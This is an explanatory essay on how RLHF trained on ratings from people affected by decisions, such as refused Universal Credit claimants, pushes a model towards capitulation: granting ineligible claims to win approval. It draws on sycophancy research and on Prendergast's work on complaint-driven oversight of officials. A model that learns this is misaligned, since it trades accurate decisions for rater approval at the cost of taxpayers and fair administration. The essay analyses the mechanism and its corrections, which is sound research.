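# Training an AI on ratings from people it must sometimes rule against

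## Correct decisions that the rater dislikes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare an AI system's outputs, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind of output they rated well. The method relies on people giving good outputs good ratings, which they may not do when the output is a decision about them.

Universal Credit is a means-tested welfare benefit in Great Britain. To claim it, a person must usually have no more than £16,000 in money, savings and investments. The government's guidance page, *Universal Credit*, gives the example of Helen, who has £17,000 and is not eligible. Suppose a language model handles Helen's claim, refuses it, politely gives the right reason, and shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under the decision. Helen was counting on the money, so she presses thumbs-down. A training process that simply counts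 ratings will treat the correct refusal as a failure.

### How ratings train a model

Before developers collect ratings, they train the model to predict text from a very large collection and then to imitate good answers, so it can already answer questions. In the next stage, as Lambert (2026) describes it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model produces several responses to the same prompt. For a claim like Helen's, one response might refuse the award, another might grant it, and another might ask for bank statements. People then judge the responses. They usually pick the better of two, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer, but they can also score a single response from 1 to 5 or give it a thumbs up or down.

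Next, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Its input is a prompt with a response, and its output is one number, the score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey with the same title as the textbook, set out the usual link between scores and choices, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

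Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Only the gap counts: add ten to both scores and every prediction stays the same. So the scores contain no absolute standard of right and wrong. If raters prefer a mistaken grant to a correct refusal, a reward model that scores the grant higher has made an accurate prediction, and nothing in its own training will flag an error. (A claimant normally sees one decision, not two. In that case developers can train the reward model to estimate the probability of a positive reaction.)

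The last step trains the original model, now called the policy, to produce high-scoring responses more often. In place of the raters, the reward model scores responses that no person has seen. Because the reward model is an imperfect substitute, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training then maximizes the policy's average score minus $\tau$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those it started with.

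When $\tau$ is small, optimisation pressure is high, meaning that training pushes the model strongly towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write this pressure as $\beta$, the inverse of the penalty's weight. They note that a developer can also apply pressure without retraining, by drawing $N$ responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Increasing $N$ then raises the pressure, as increasing $\beta$ does. How many refusals turn into grants depends on this pressure and the gap in scores.

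Helen's thumbs-down becomes one of many examples from which the reward model learns which features of a response tend to go with bad ratings. Refusing is an obvious candidate, so scores may then fall for refusals sent to people who never rated anything. Developers often build the reward model from a language model, so it may well contain the £16,000 limit, but training uses the limit only as far as it helps predict ratings.

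This problem differs from over-optimisation, the failure that people in the field usually worry about. Lambert describes over-optimisation as the score continuing to climb while the quality it was meant to track peaks and then declines. One common cause is a policy finding quirks in the reward model, such as odd phrases that happen to score well. Helen's case doesn't require a quirk, because a reward model that copied the claimants' preferences perfectly would still favour paying her. The penalty for drifting would slow the policy's move in that direction but not reverse it.

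Companies do not normally train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains why the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that was too eager to please, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval among the things its training rewards. It supports using thumbs ratings because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That seems right for most of what a chatbot does, since users are well placed to know if a recipe is bad or code does not run. Other developers are warier. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose makers use predicted thumbs ratings only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses, not as a direct training target.

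### Who does the rating

Much of the data behind RLHF comes from paid annotators, who follow instructions when comparing responses to other people's prompts. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), has a section on whose preferences the method captures. It lists the hired labelers, the researchers who wrote their instructions, and the customers whose prompts made up the data, and notes that those customers do not represent everyone the models affect.

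Paid annotators are hardly neutral. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions change annotators' preferences and that the change carries over into the trained model. But Helen loses a benefit when the AI refuses her request, and an annotator who reads the refusal does not. This makes Helen an affected rater, a person who rates a decision and gains or loses by it.

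There is a serious argument against ignoring affected raters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators following guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product, so that training on annotators alone optimises for the wrong audience. Helen also knows whether the letter made sense to her and whether the savings figure in it was hers, which no annotator can know. Lambert, crediting the AI researcher John Schulman, raises the narrower question of whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the answer. Separating the two roles might reduce flattery, but it becomes awkward in a long conversation, where somebody has to choose a response before the exchange can continue.

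Outside experts could also judge whether decisions are correct. The British government's GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about official guidance, uses experts in a similar way. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), subject experts and automated tools assess the accuracy of its answers, while users report their satisfaction in surveys. GOV.UK Chat does not decide anyone's claim, so its users have less reason to resent an accurate answer, but the same arrangement would also work for a system that did. Expertise is not quite enough, though, because an assessor whose bonus rose with the number of refusals could know the rules perfectly and still have a reason to get Helen's case wrong. An independent check is a judgment of whether a decision was correct, made by someone who neither gains nor loses by it.

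### What a thumbs-down can mean

An adverse decision is an output that refuses something to the person who receives it or finds against them, whether or not it is correct. A decision that only reduces an award can also be adverse. Another claimant in the guidance, Leeroy, has £14,500 in savings, which reduces his award by £147.90 a month, and he might dislike that decision as much as Helen dislikes hers.

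Helen's thumbs-down could mean that the decision was wrong. The guidance excludes personal injury compensation from savings for the first twelve months after a person receives it. If £2,000 of Helen's £17,000 came from such a payment six months ago, only £15,000 counts and she qualifies for a reduced award. In that case the developers need the warning her rating provides, and training should change the decision.

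A rater may also dislike a correct decision because it was badly explained. A message reading only "not eligible" leaves Helen to guess why. A better one would give the limit and list the accounts that counted towards it. It might also tell claimants who owe money that debts do not reduce the savings total, but that using savings to pay off a debt does not count as deliberately getting rid of money to obtain the benefit. In this case, training should change the wording but not the refusal. Developers can find such faults by asking for a procedural rating, separate from any rating of the result, that covers how the system handled the case (the explanation, the respect shown, and the chance to be heard).

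In the remaining case, as in the opening example, the decision was correct and clearly explained, but Helen wanted the money. Training should change nothing in this case. However, a thumbs-down looks the same in all of these cases, and an angry claimant may have several reasons at once.

Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations*, supply a name and a simple model for the last case. Outcome-induced bias is the part of a rating caused by the result the rater received, not by the quality of the work rated. Their own examples are students rating courses and authors rating reviews of their papers. They write each rating as a sum:

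$$y = x + b + z$$

where $y$ is the rating, $x$ the true quality, $b$ the outcome-induced bias and $z$ random noise. Some invented numbers show how it works. Say the system handles two claims equally well and deserves 7 out of 10 for each. Helen, whom it refused, takes off 3 for the result and adds 1 because she is in a good mood, so she gives a 5. An eligible claimant adds 3 for the award, takes off 1 because the page loaded slowly, and gives a 9. Wang and colleagues set the biases to add up to zero over all the ratings, as they do here, because ratings alone cannot reveal whether losers mark down or winners mark up. Note also that a wrong decision and a bad explanation both lower $x$. Even someone who managed to remove $b$ completely would still need an independent check to tell them apart.

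Collecting more ratings averages out $z$, since good moods and slow pages cancel out over thousands of claimants, but it does not remove $b$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that, for annotators in general, a consistent shift in one direction survives averaging even when the raters work independently. Benefit decisions have a further difficulty that courses mostly lack. A course usually has students with good grades and students with bad ones, so an analyst can compare their ratings of the same teaching. But everyone who rates a refusal has just been refused, so the analyst has no such comparison to make.

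Mistakes in the claimant's favour are even harder to spot. If the system wrongly pays Helen, she has good reason to press thumbs-up, and if she does, the error is recorded as a success.

Disliking a correct decision is easy to confuse with outcome bias or with thinking the decision unfair. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it happened to turn out. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes the standard experiment, in which people rate the same decision before and after learning its result. Those people need not have a stake in it. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) draws on social science that separates a favourable outcome from a fair one, where fairness depends on how one's own treatment compares with other people's. Helen might agree that a savings limit is fair so long as it applies to everyone and still dislike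 being refused, but a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down cannot record both opinions.

### Refusals for the person's own good, and refusals for other people's

Suppose a bank's fraud system blocks a transfer that a customer insists on making. The customer is furious and gives the service a low rating. A week later the payee turns out to be a swindler, and the customer is grateful. This is a denial that protects the person, meaning a correct denial that the recipient would endorse once they knew its consequences.

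The refusal of Helen's claim is a different kind of denial. It is a denial that protects others, meaning a correct denial that leaves the recipient worse off even on reflection. Nothing Helen learns later will show her that she was better off without the payments. The refusal benefits taxpayers and, perhaps, claimants with less money than Helen. They never see the decision and can't rate it, so ratings from claimants reflect the harm to her but not the benefit to others.

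A remedy that works for the bank can therefore fail completely for the benefits office. The bank's customer rates the decision more accurately when asked again after a week, or when told about the swindle before rating. After a week, Helen still does not have the money, and more information will not make her rating more accurate if she was fully informed to begin with. Either somebody other than the recipient has to judge whether the refusal was correct, or the developers have to give weight to the people on the other side of the decision.

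Real cases are not always clear-cut. Under the Universal Credit guidance, claimants who report a change in their savings late may have their later payments reduced until they have repaid any overpayment. A prompt refusal gives some protection to a claimant who would have to repay the money, though how much depends on how likely the mistake is to be discovered. Some people would be grateful for a refusal if they understood it, but the institution refusing them can easily assume that everyone would. A developer who makes that assumption will choose remedies that cannot work for people like Helen.

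### How this differs from sycophancy

In AI research, sycophancy broadly means sacrificing accuracy or sound judgment to agree with or please the user. Most of the research focuses more narrowly on beliefs. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied stance that conflicts with the facts or good judgment, and in their formal treatment they count agreement with a false stance. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several definitions, including a looser one from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose sycophants do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy".

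Helen need not hold any false belief. Suppose she writes that she knows she is £1,000 over the limit and asks the system to let the claim through anyway. Submitting a claim arguably implies "I am eligible", which would bring her case under the narrow definition, but here she has said that she is not. If the model pays her, it has not agreed with anything false, so a count of agreements with false beliefs would miss the case. The better word is capitulation, which means granting what should be denied in order to avoid a bad rating or a complaint. A human official who capitulates has a motive, but a model can do so without one if training has made grants more likely because refusals drew bad ratings.

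Capitulating is also different from being nice. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates "substantive" sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts towards the user, from "social" sycophancy, which can leave the judgment unchanged. A warm letter that acknowledges Helen's disappointment but still refuses her claim is not a capitulation.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* describes how researchers commonly test for substantive sycophancy. They give a model the same task with different user opinions attached, or push back on an answer to see whether it holds. A benefits system that had learned to approve every claim could pass both tests, because its decision would be the same whatever the claimant believed, and no claimant would have reason to push back.

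## A worked example: a benefits system trained on claimants' ratings

Suppose a benefits agency uses a language model to decide 1,000 claims and then trains the model on the claimants' ratings. Every figure about this agency is invented, and real agencies have messier error rates. Of the claimants, 600 are eligible and 400, like Helen, are not. The model decides correctly 90% of the time in each group:

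| | Granted | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| 600 eligible claims | 540 | 60 (errors) |
| 400 ineligible claims | 40 (errors) | 360 |

The model has issued 420 denials, 60 of them wrong. If everyone who is denied presses thumbs-down, six out of seven thumbs-down ratings are for correct decisions. Nobody complains about the 40 wrongful grants. The economist Canice Prendergast made this asymmetry central to a model of complaints against public officials.

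Claimants probably distinguish between wrong and correct refusals better than that. Suppose nine in ten of the people wrongly refused press the thumbs-down button, but only half of those correctly refused do. The agency then receives 234 thumbs-down ratings, 54 of them for wrongful refusals. A caseworker who reopened all 234 files would find nearly all the wrongful refusals, so the ratings are useful as a list of cases to check. But a training process that counts ratings would count all 234 against the system without checking the files.

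In the simple case, where every grant earns a thumbs-up and every denial a thumbs-down, such a process rewards paying everyone far more than it rewards accuracy. The current model gets 580 thumbs-up. A perfect model would get 600, because correcting the 60 wrongful denials would add 60 and correcting the 40 wrongful grants would remove 40. A model that paid everyone would get 1,000, which is 420 more than the current model, but it would make 400 errors.

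### From a preference to a rate of wrongful grants

These counts show which way the ratings push the model. To estimate how far, we can use the central formula that Shapira and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They study agreement with false beliefs and do not discuss benefits, but their formula holds for any property of a response that can be scored, so "grants an ineligible claim" can replace "agrees with a false belief". The substitution and the numbers used with it are not theirs.

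The Bradley–Terry model needs comparisons, which chatbot companies sometimes collect by generating two answers to a user's own prompt and letting the user click the better one, a set-up that *Users as Annotators* (2025) calls comparison mode. Suppose the agency does the same with two draft decisions, one granting the claim and one denying it, and that ineligible claimants prefer the grant in 80% of pairs. (The other 20% may worry about having to pay the money back.) A reward model that fits these choices must score the grant higher by

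$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The next step is to train the policy against those scores. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying close to the original model, the result has an exact form:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $x$ is the claim, $y$ is a response, $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the original model's probabilities, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. Training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, a weight that grows with the score. Dividing by the average weight, $Z_x(\beta)$, makes the probabilities add up to one.

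For a choice between granting and denying, this multiplies the odds of a grant by $4^\beta$. The original model grants 10% of ineligible claims, which is odds of 1 to 9. At $\beta = 1$ the odds become 4 to 9, so the model grants about 31% of ineligible claims. At $\beta = 2$ they are 16 to 9, or 64%, and at $\beta = 3$ they are 64 to 9, or about 88%.

Eligible claimants also like being paid. If they too prefer the grant in 80% of pairs, the same arithmetic gives the results for all 1,000 claims:

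| Optimisation pressure | Wrongful grants | Wrongful denials | All errors | Claims granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 580 |
| β = 1 | 123 | 16 | 139 | 707 |
| β = 2 | 256 | 4 | 260 | 852 |
| β = 3 | 351 | 1 | 352 | 950 |

Wrongful denials almost vanish, which is a real benefit and the one claimants would notice. Very light training even reduces total errors. At $\beta = 0.2$ the model makes about 98 errors instead of 100, because at first it corrects wrongful denials faster than it adds wrongful grants. The total passes 100 again at roughly $\beta = 0.37$. An agency that tried the method cautiously could therefore see a small improvement, conclude that the ratings work, and train more heavily on them.

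### The covariance result

Real responses vary in more than whether they grant the claim. There are curt refusals and kind ones, and their scores differ. To deal with this, Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let $g$ be 1 if a response grants the claim and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{grant rate after training} - \text{grant rate before} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

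The covariance is taken over the original model's responses. Training makes grants more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that grants have higher weights than denials on average. The formula reproduces the earlier figure. If a denial scores 0 and a grant scores $\ln 4$, the weights at $\beta = 1$ are 1 and 4. The average weight is then $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3$ and the covariance is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (4 - 1) = 0.27$, so the grant rate rises by $0.27 / 1.3$, or about 0.21, from 10% to 31%.

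The factor $0.1 \times 0.9$ shrinks towards zero as the original model becomes more certain, so training has little to amplify in a model that hardly ever grants ineligible claims. If the agency's model wrongly granted only one ineligible claim in 1,000, the rate would be 0.4% at $\beta = 1$ and 1.6% at $\beta = 2$. This protection is good but incomplete, because by $\beta = 3$ the rate is 6%, about sixty times its starting value.

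When the pressure is low, the direction of the change depends only on the average scores of grants and refusals. At high pressure, rare responses with extreme scores have the most influence. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the drift reverses as pressure rises. In a made-up benefits version, every grant scores 1. Most refusals score 0, but one in twenty is so well written that it scores 5. The average refusal scores 0.25, and at $\beta = 0.5$ training favours grants. At $\beta = 1$ it favours refusals, because the few excellent ones have so much weight. In principle, a good enough letter could make training favour a correct refusal. But a score of 5 against 1 means that about 98% of claimants would prefer the well-written refusal to a grant, which no agency should count on.

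### Which comparisons create the gap

Comparisons between two refusals teach the reward model about wording. Only a comparison between a grant and a denial can teach it to prefer one to the other. Shapira and colleagues build their measure of rater bias, the mixed-pair bias statistic, from comparisons of that kind:

$$B(x) = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P(\text{grant preferred})}{P(\text{denial preferred})}$$

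The average covers all pairs of one grant and one denial that the original model might produce for the claim. When the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, $B(x)$ equals the average score of a grant minus the average score of a denial. In the example, raters split 80 to 20 on every pair, so $B(x)$ and this gap are both $\ln 4$. If the preferences don't fit the model, the gap can be negative even when $B(x)$ is positive, but a large enough $B(x)$ still guarantees a positive gap.

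Because the statistic averages log-odds, a few lopsided preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Raters can favour grants in nearly all pairs and still produce a reward model that scores grants lower on average, if a few grants lose almost every time, perhaps because they come with a repayment plan that everyone hates. So an agency can't infer the direction of the drift from a figure such as "claimants preferred the grant 80% of the time" unless the preference is fairly even across pairs.

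Checking that raters agree with one another cannot remove a bias they share, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, and in this example it strengthens the bias's effect. Suppose the agency shows each pair of drafts to three people in Helen's position and records the majority's choice, to weed out careless answers. The majority prefers the grant about 90% of the time, so the gap rises from 1.39 to 2.15, and at $\beta = 1$ the model wrongly grants 49% of ineligible claims instead of 31%.

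### Adding experts

The agency could also hire people to make an independent check. Suppose experts look at the same pairs of drafts and prefer the correct decision 90% of the time. On an ineligible claim, their choices give the grant a score $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, below the denial. The agency trains one reward model on claimants and another on experts, and adds the two scores with weights $w$ and $1 - w$. The combined gap is

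$$w \ln 4 - (1 - w)\ln 9$$

It is zero when $w = \ln 9 / (\ln 4 + \ln 9)$, or about 61%. Training reduces wrongful grants below that weight and increases them above it. At $\beta = 3$, the rate of wrongful grants falls from 10% to about 3% with equal weights, but rises to 22% if claimants have 70% of the weight.

Claimants can have more than half the weight here without doing harm, but the threshold depends on how strongly each group feels. If claimants prefer the grant in 95% of pairs instead of 80%, the threshold drops to 43%, and equal weights are no longer safe. The threshold also depends on the method. If an agency pools all the comparisons and trains a single reward model, which may well be simpler, it reaches the threshold when claimants supply 57% of the comparisons.

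The claimants' ratings add nothing to accuracy in this example, because it gives claimants no information that the experts lack. At $\beta = 1$, equal weights leave about 39 errors in 1,000 claims, and training on the experts alone leaves about 12. Real claimants know things that experts don't, which is the reason to include their ratings, but a weighted sum is a crude way to use that knowledge because it also adds their wish to be paid.

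### A penalty on wrongful grants

Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which in their setting is a penalty on agreement. They start from the policy that ordinary training would produce, and look for the policy closest to it (in Kullback–Leibler divergence) among those that are no more sycophantic than the original model. There is exactly one, and a developer can reach it by subtracting a fixed amount, $\lambda$, from the score of every response that agrees with a false belief. In the benefits version, the developer subtracts it from every grant of an ineligible claim:

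$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average weight of the grants and $m_0$ is the average weight of the denials. In the example, $m_1/m_0$ is $4^\beta$, so $\lambda$ is $\ln 4$ at every level of pressure. The penalty cancels the claimants' preference exactly, and the rate of wrongful grants goes back to 10%.

This correction is attractive because it preserves the useful parts of the ratings. It lowers the score of every grant of an ineligible claim by the same amount, so the ranking of refusals against one another does not change, and the model can still learn from claimants to give a reason in a refusal letter rather than just say "not eligible". Ratings on eligible claims are unaffected, so training on them still removes wrongful denials. The penalty keeps wrongful grants from increasing, but it does not remove the 40 that the original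 model made.

The penalty is difficult to apply because it covers only prompts that convey a false belief or, in this example, ineligible claims. The developers must therefore already know which claims are ineligible, but deciding that was the model's job. If they avoided this problem by penalizing every grant, they would also cancel the claimants' preference on eligible claims, and the 60 wrongful denials would come back.

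This is not entirely circular, because the agency needs the right answers only for the claims it trains on, and the trained model can then decide others. The answers can also be imperfect. If a check catches 90% of ineligible training claims and misses the rest at random, the rate of wrongful grants at $\beta = 3$ is about 18%, compared with 88% without the penalty. But the misses may not be random, since a check that relies on the same bank records as the model will tend to miss the same hidden savings. An agency with reliable answers could instead train on them alone, as with the experts above, but the penalty also keeps the useful part of the claimants' ratings.

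For chatbots, the hard part is detecting when the penalty should apply. A computer can easily tell whether a decision grants a claim, but a chatbot can endorse a false belief by leaving something out. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy may learn to exploit the errors of whatever detector enforces the penalty. They did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic answers.

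### How often reward models lean towards agreement

The example assumes that every ineligible claim has a gap in favour of granting. To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first reply. They generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to side with the user in half of them and to be accurate in the other half. They then scored all the responses with three public reward models.

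Each of the three reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, although the largest model had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The models scored the correction higher on most prompts, which is a better result than the benefits example might suggest.

The overall rate of wrongful grants can rise even if the gap favours granting in only a minority of ineligible claims. Suppose that 35% of ineligible claims have a gap of $\ln 4$ towards granting and the other 65% have an equal gap towards denying. The overall rate rises from 10% to about 12% at $\beta = 1$ and 31% at $\beta = 3$, because the rate can fall by at most 10 percentage points where the gap favours denial but can rise by up to 90 where it favours granting.

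Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They drew $N$ responses from a different model and kept the highest-scoring one (best-of-$N$ selection). A larger $N$ produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the gap favoured agreement, and fewer on the other prompts. They also found that the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

Best-of-$N$ can turn a small difference in scores into many wrongful grants, because it picks the highest-scoring draft regardless of the margin. If every grant outscores every denial, the agency's model issues a wrongful grant whenever at least one of the $N$ drafts is a grant. When each draft has a 10% chance of being a grant, that happens 34% of the time with four drafts and 88% of the time with twenty.

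The 30–40% figure calls for caution because the agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone as well as content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly be rewarding an encouraging style, and they did not control for length. At least one question is not a clear test, since it asks for the model's favourite colour and has the user suggest blue. The reward models are also small by commercial standards. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training has neither and can also over-optimise, as described earlier, so the percentages in the benefits example are better read as showing the direction and rough order of magnitude of the effect than as a forecast.

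Evidence from complete training runs is mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed three families of open models through each stage of training and measured sycophancy in three ways. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models had learned to imitate good answers. Three of the four increases were in one family, OLMo 3, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also finds sycophancy emerging at the preference stage in an OLMo 3 model. Training that model on the preferred responses alone, without the rejected ones, produced less than half of the increase. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples from the preference data made little difference, which is discouraging for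 an agency that hopes to delete its worst comparisons and keep the rest.

These results fit the covariance formula reasonably well, since it predicts an increase only where the scores favour agreement. But they count against the broader idea that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training. Giving way when a user simply objects may be an exception, and it is the behaviour closest to reversing a refusal because a claimant disputes it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that models trained only to predict text largely keep their answer after such an objection, and that every later version they tested gives way more often. Some of those later versions had so far been trained only to imitate answers, so preferences need not be the whole cause. None of this research used ratings from people whose claims a model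 had refused.

### Whether it matters who wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer agreement to a correct answer. Some may find agreement kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, and others may share the mistake. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because that person is the most likely to hold the belief in it. They conjecture, but did not test, that this arrangement, which they call author-coupled labelling, produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings by independent people.

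*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It used a language model to grade how far responses in three preference datasets validated the user. For each dataset, it reports how often people preferred the more validating response minus how often they preferred the less validating one. When the user had made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts. It was 3.4 points in a dataset rated by crowdworkers who were told to choose as if they had written the request, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries.

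That ordering fits the conjecture's prediction, but other results in the same analysis do not. Over all claims, the crowdworkers favoured validation slightly more than the Arena voters did. When users made an invalid claim but seemed open to correction, the Arena voters preferred the less validating response by 3.5 points. The datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions to raters, any of which could explain the gaps. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the data, so the half of the conjecture about policies remains open.

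A comparison within one dataset would be more convincing, and Community Alignment would allow one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains that the dataset's annotators rated responses both to prompts they had written and to a fixed set of prompts. The two kinds of prompt still differ, though, because a language model drafted the fixed ones.

The conjecture is more plausible for benefit claims than for questions of fact, but for a different reason. A claimant always "writes the prompt", and Helen prefers the grant because she would receive the money, whatever she believes about the savings limit. The agency could measure this effect directly by showing the same two drafts, with the names removed, to Helen and to a claimant with no stake in her case. If Helen's group chose the grant in 80% of pairs and the strangers in 50%, the strangers' comparisons would produce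 no gap, and the whole $\ln 4$ would be due to who was rating.

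## Police officers in Los Angeles overseen through public complaints

The benefits agency in the worked example could reopen every file that drew a thumbs-down and penalise only the refusals that proved wrong. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, showed that officials under such a system can still be better off giving people what they want, even though correct refusals go unpunished. He later tested the idea on the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD), where the adverse decision is an arrest and the person who complains about it is often the suspect.

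### When an honest denial is the riskier choice

In Prendergast's model, an official decides whether to grant a client some benefit, such as a welfare payment, a visa or freedom from arrest. Half the clients deserve it. The official sees a signal that indicates the right decision with probability $q$, and effort raises $q$. The client knows the right decision and can complain with almost no trouble. The official's supervisor knows only the decision and whether the client complained, unless the supervisor pays for an investigation, which always uncovers the truth. A supervisor who finds an error reverses the decision and penalises the official.

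In the main version, clients want the benefit equally whether or not they deserve it. A client who is wrongly denied will complain, because an investigation would correct the mistake. A client who is correctly denied stays quiet, because an investigation would only confirm the denial, and so does a client who receives the benefit by mistake, because a complaint could only take it away. The supervisor therefore hears about every wrongful denial but no wrongful grants, and can find those only by searching through all the grants, most of which are correct.

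Now suppose the official's signal points to a denial. The official will deny honestly only if

$$(1-q)\,\rho_c \le q\,\rho_n$$

Here $\rho_c$ is the chance that the supervisor investigates a denial after a complaint, and $\rho_n$ is the chance that the supervisor checks a grant, which never draws a complaint. The left side is the official's risk of being punished for an honest denial, which happens if the signal is wrong (probability $1-q$) and the supervisor investigates the client's complaint. The right side is the risk of being punished for capitulating, which happens if the grant is wrong (probability $q$) and the supervisor checks it. The size of the penalty multiplies both sides and cancels out, so harsher punishment does not help.

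If a supervisor investigates every complaint, an official who is right 90% of the time runs a 10% risk of a penalty for an honest denial. Giving in is therefore safer unless the supervisor also checks at least one grant in nine. The supervisor has little reason to check that many, because only one grant in ten is wrong when officials are honest. In Prendergast's main numerical example, where the cost of checking rises with the square of the checking rate, a supervisor who cared only about finding errors would check 10% of grants. The risk from giving in would then be 9%, just below the risk from honesty. With these costs, the supervisor checks too few grants to make honesty safer for any official who ever makes mistakes, though with other costs the supervisor may check enough.

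The same inequality would apply if an AI developer reviewed only the decisions that drew a thumbs-down. Even if the reviews were independent and flawless, and a thumbs-down did not itself reduce the reward, training would still push the policy towards granting requests, because only denials could lose reward.

### What supervisors can do about it

A supervisor can restore honesty by making denials less risky for the official or grants riskier. Prendergast finds that it is best to do both, by leaving some valid complaints uninvestigated and checking more of the grants that nobody complained about. His equations give the following figures for 1,000 cases and an official who is right only 60% of the time.

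| | Best checking if officials were honest anyway | Best checking that keeps them honest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid complaints investigated, of 200 | 200 | 158 |
| Grants checked without a complaint, of 500 | 200 | 263 |
| Wrongful grants corrected, of 200 | 80 | 105 |
| All errors corrected, of 400 | 280 | 263 |

The supervisor carries out more checks in total (421 instead of 400) but corrects fewer errors. Clients also do worse, since more wrongful denials stand and fewer wrongful grants do. Prendergast also predicts that agencies will take longer over decisions than the value of the extra information alone would justify, because an official who spends longer on a case becomes surer of the answer and has less to fear from an honest denial.

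These distortions shrink as officials become more accurate. With an official who is right 90% of the time, the supervisor can still investigate 99% of complaints and needs to check only 11% of grants. The supervisor ignores a larger number of valid complaints when the official is worse, which is roughly the opposite of what most people would want. In *Bureaucratic Responses* (2016), Prendergast extends the argument and claims that agencies ignore the most credible complaints. None of this proves that a real agency that dismisses valid complaints, as some benefit agencies have, is making a sensible trade-off.

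Prendergast rules out nuisance complaints by assuming that investigations never err. In a nuisance complaint, a client who knows the denial was correct complains anyway, hoping the supervisor will get it wrong. If investigations can err, such complaints become worthwhile, and an official can suffer for a correct denial. Accuracy would then protect officials much less than these figures suggest.

### Why not let the clients choose?

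If clients wanted the benefit only when they should have it, they would report mistakes in both directions and the problem would disappear. But then nobody would need an official, because the clients could choose for themselves. As Prendergast puts it, "when bureaucracies work well, consumer choice works better". This leads to his central claim that institutions use officials where they cannot trust clients to choose the right outcome, and for the same reason they cannot trust those clients to oversee the outcome through complaints.

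He allows for exceptions when wrongly refusing someone would do great harm. It may then be best to let people decide, even if some abuse the privilege, as with emergency calls. Many cases fall in between, such as patients who would like a medical test just in case but want it more when they are ill. The claim is strongest for benefits that people want equally whether or not they qualify, which is close to Helen's position.

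### Hiring people who disagree with the clients

An agency can also take this problem into account when it hires officials. In *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* (2001), Prendergast argued that public agencies tend to hire people who are biased against their clients, because the bias makes them work harder. *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004) explains why. Officials rarely earn more for better decisions, so much of their effort has to come from caring how cases turn out. An official who cares about clients will work to be accurate only if accuracy is good for clients.

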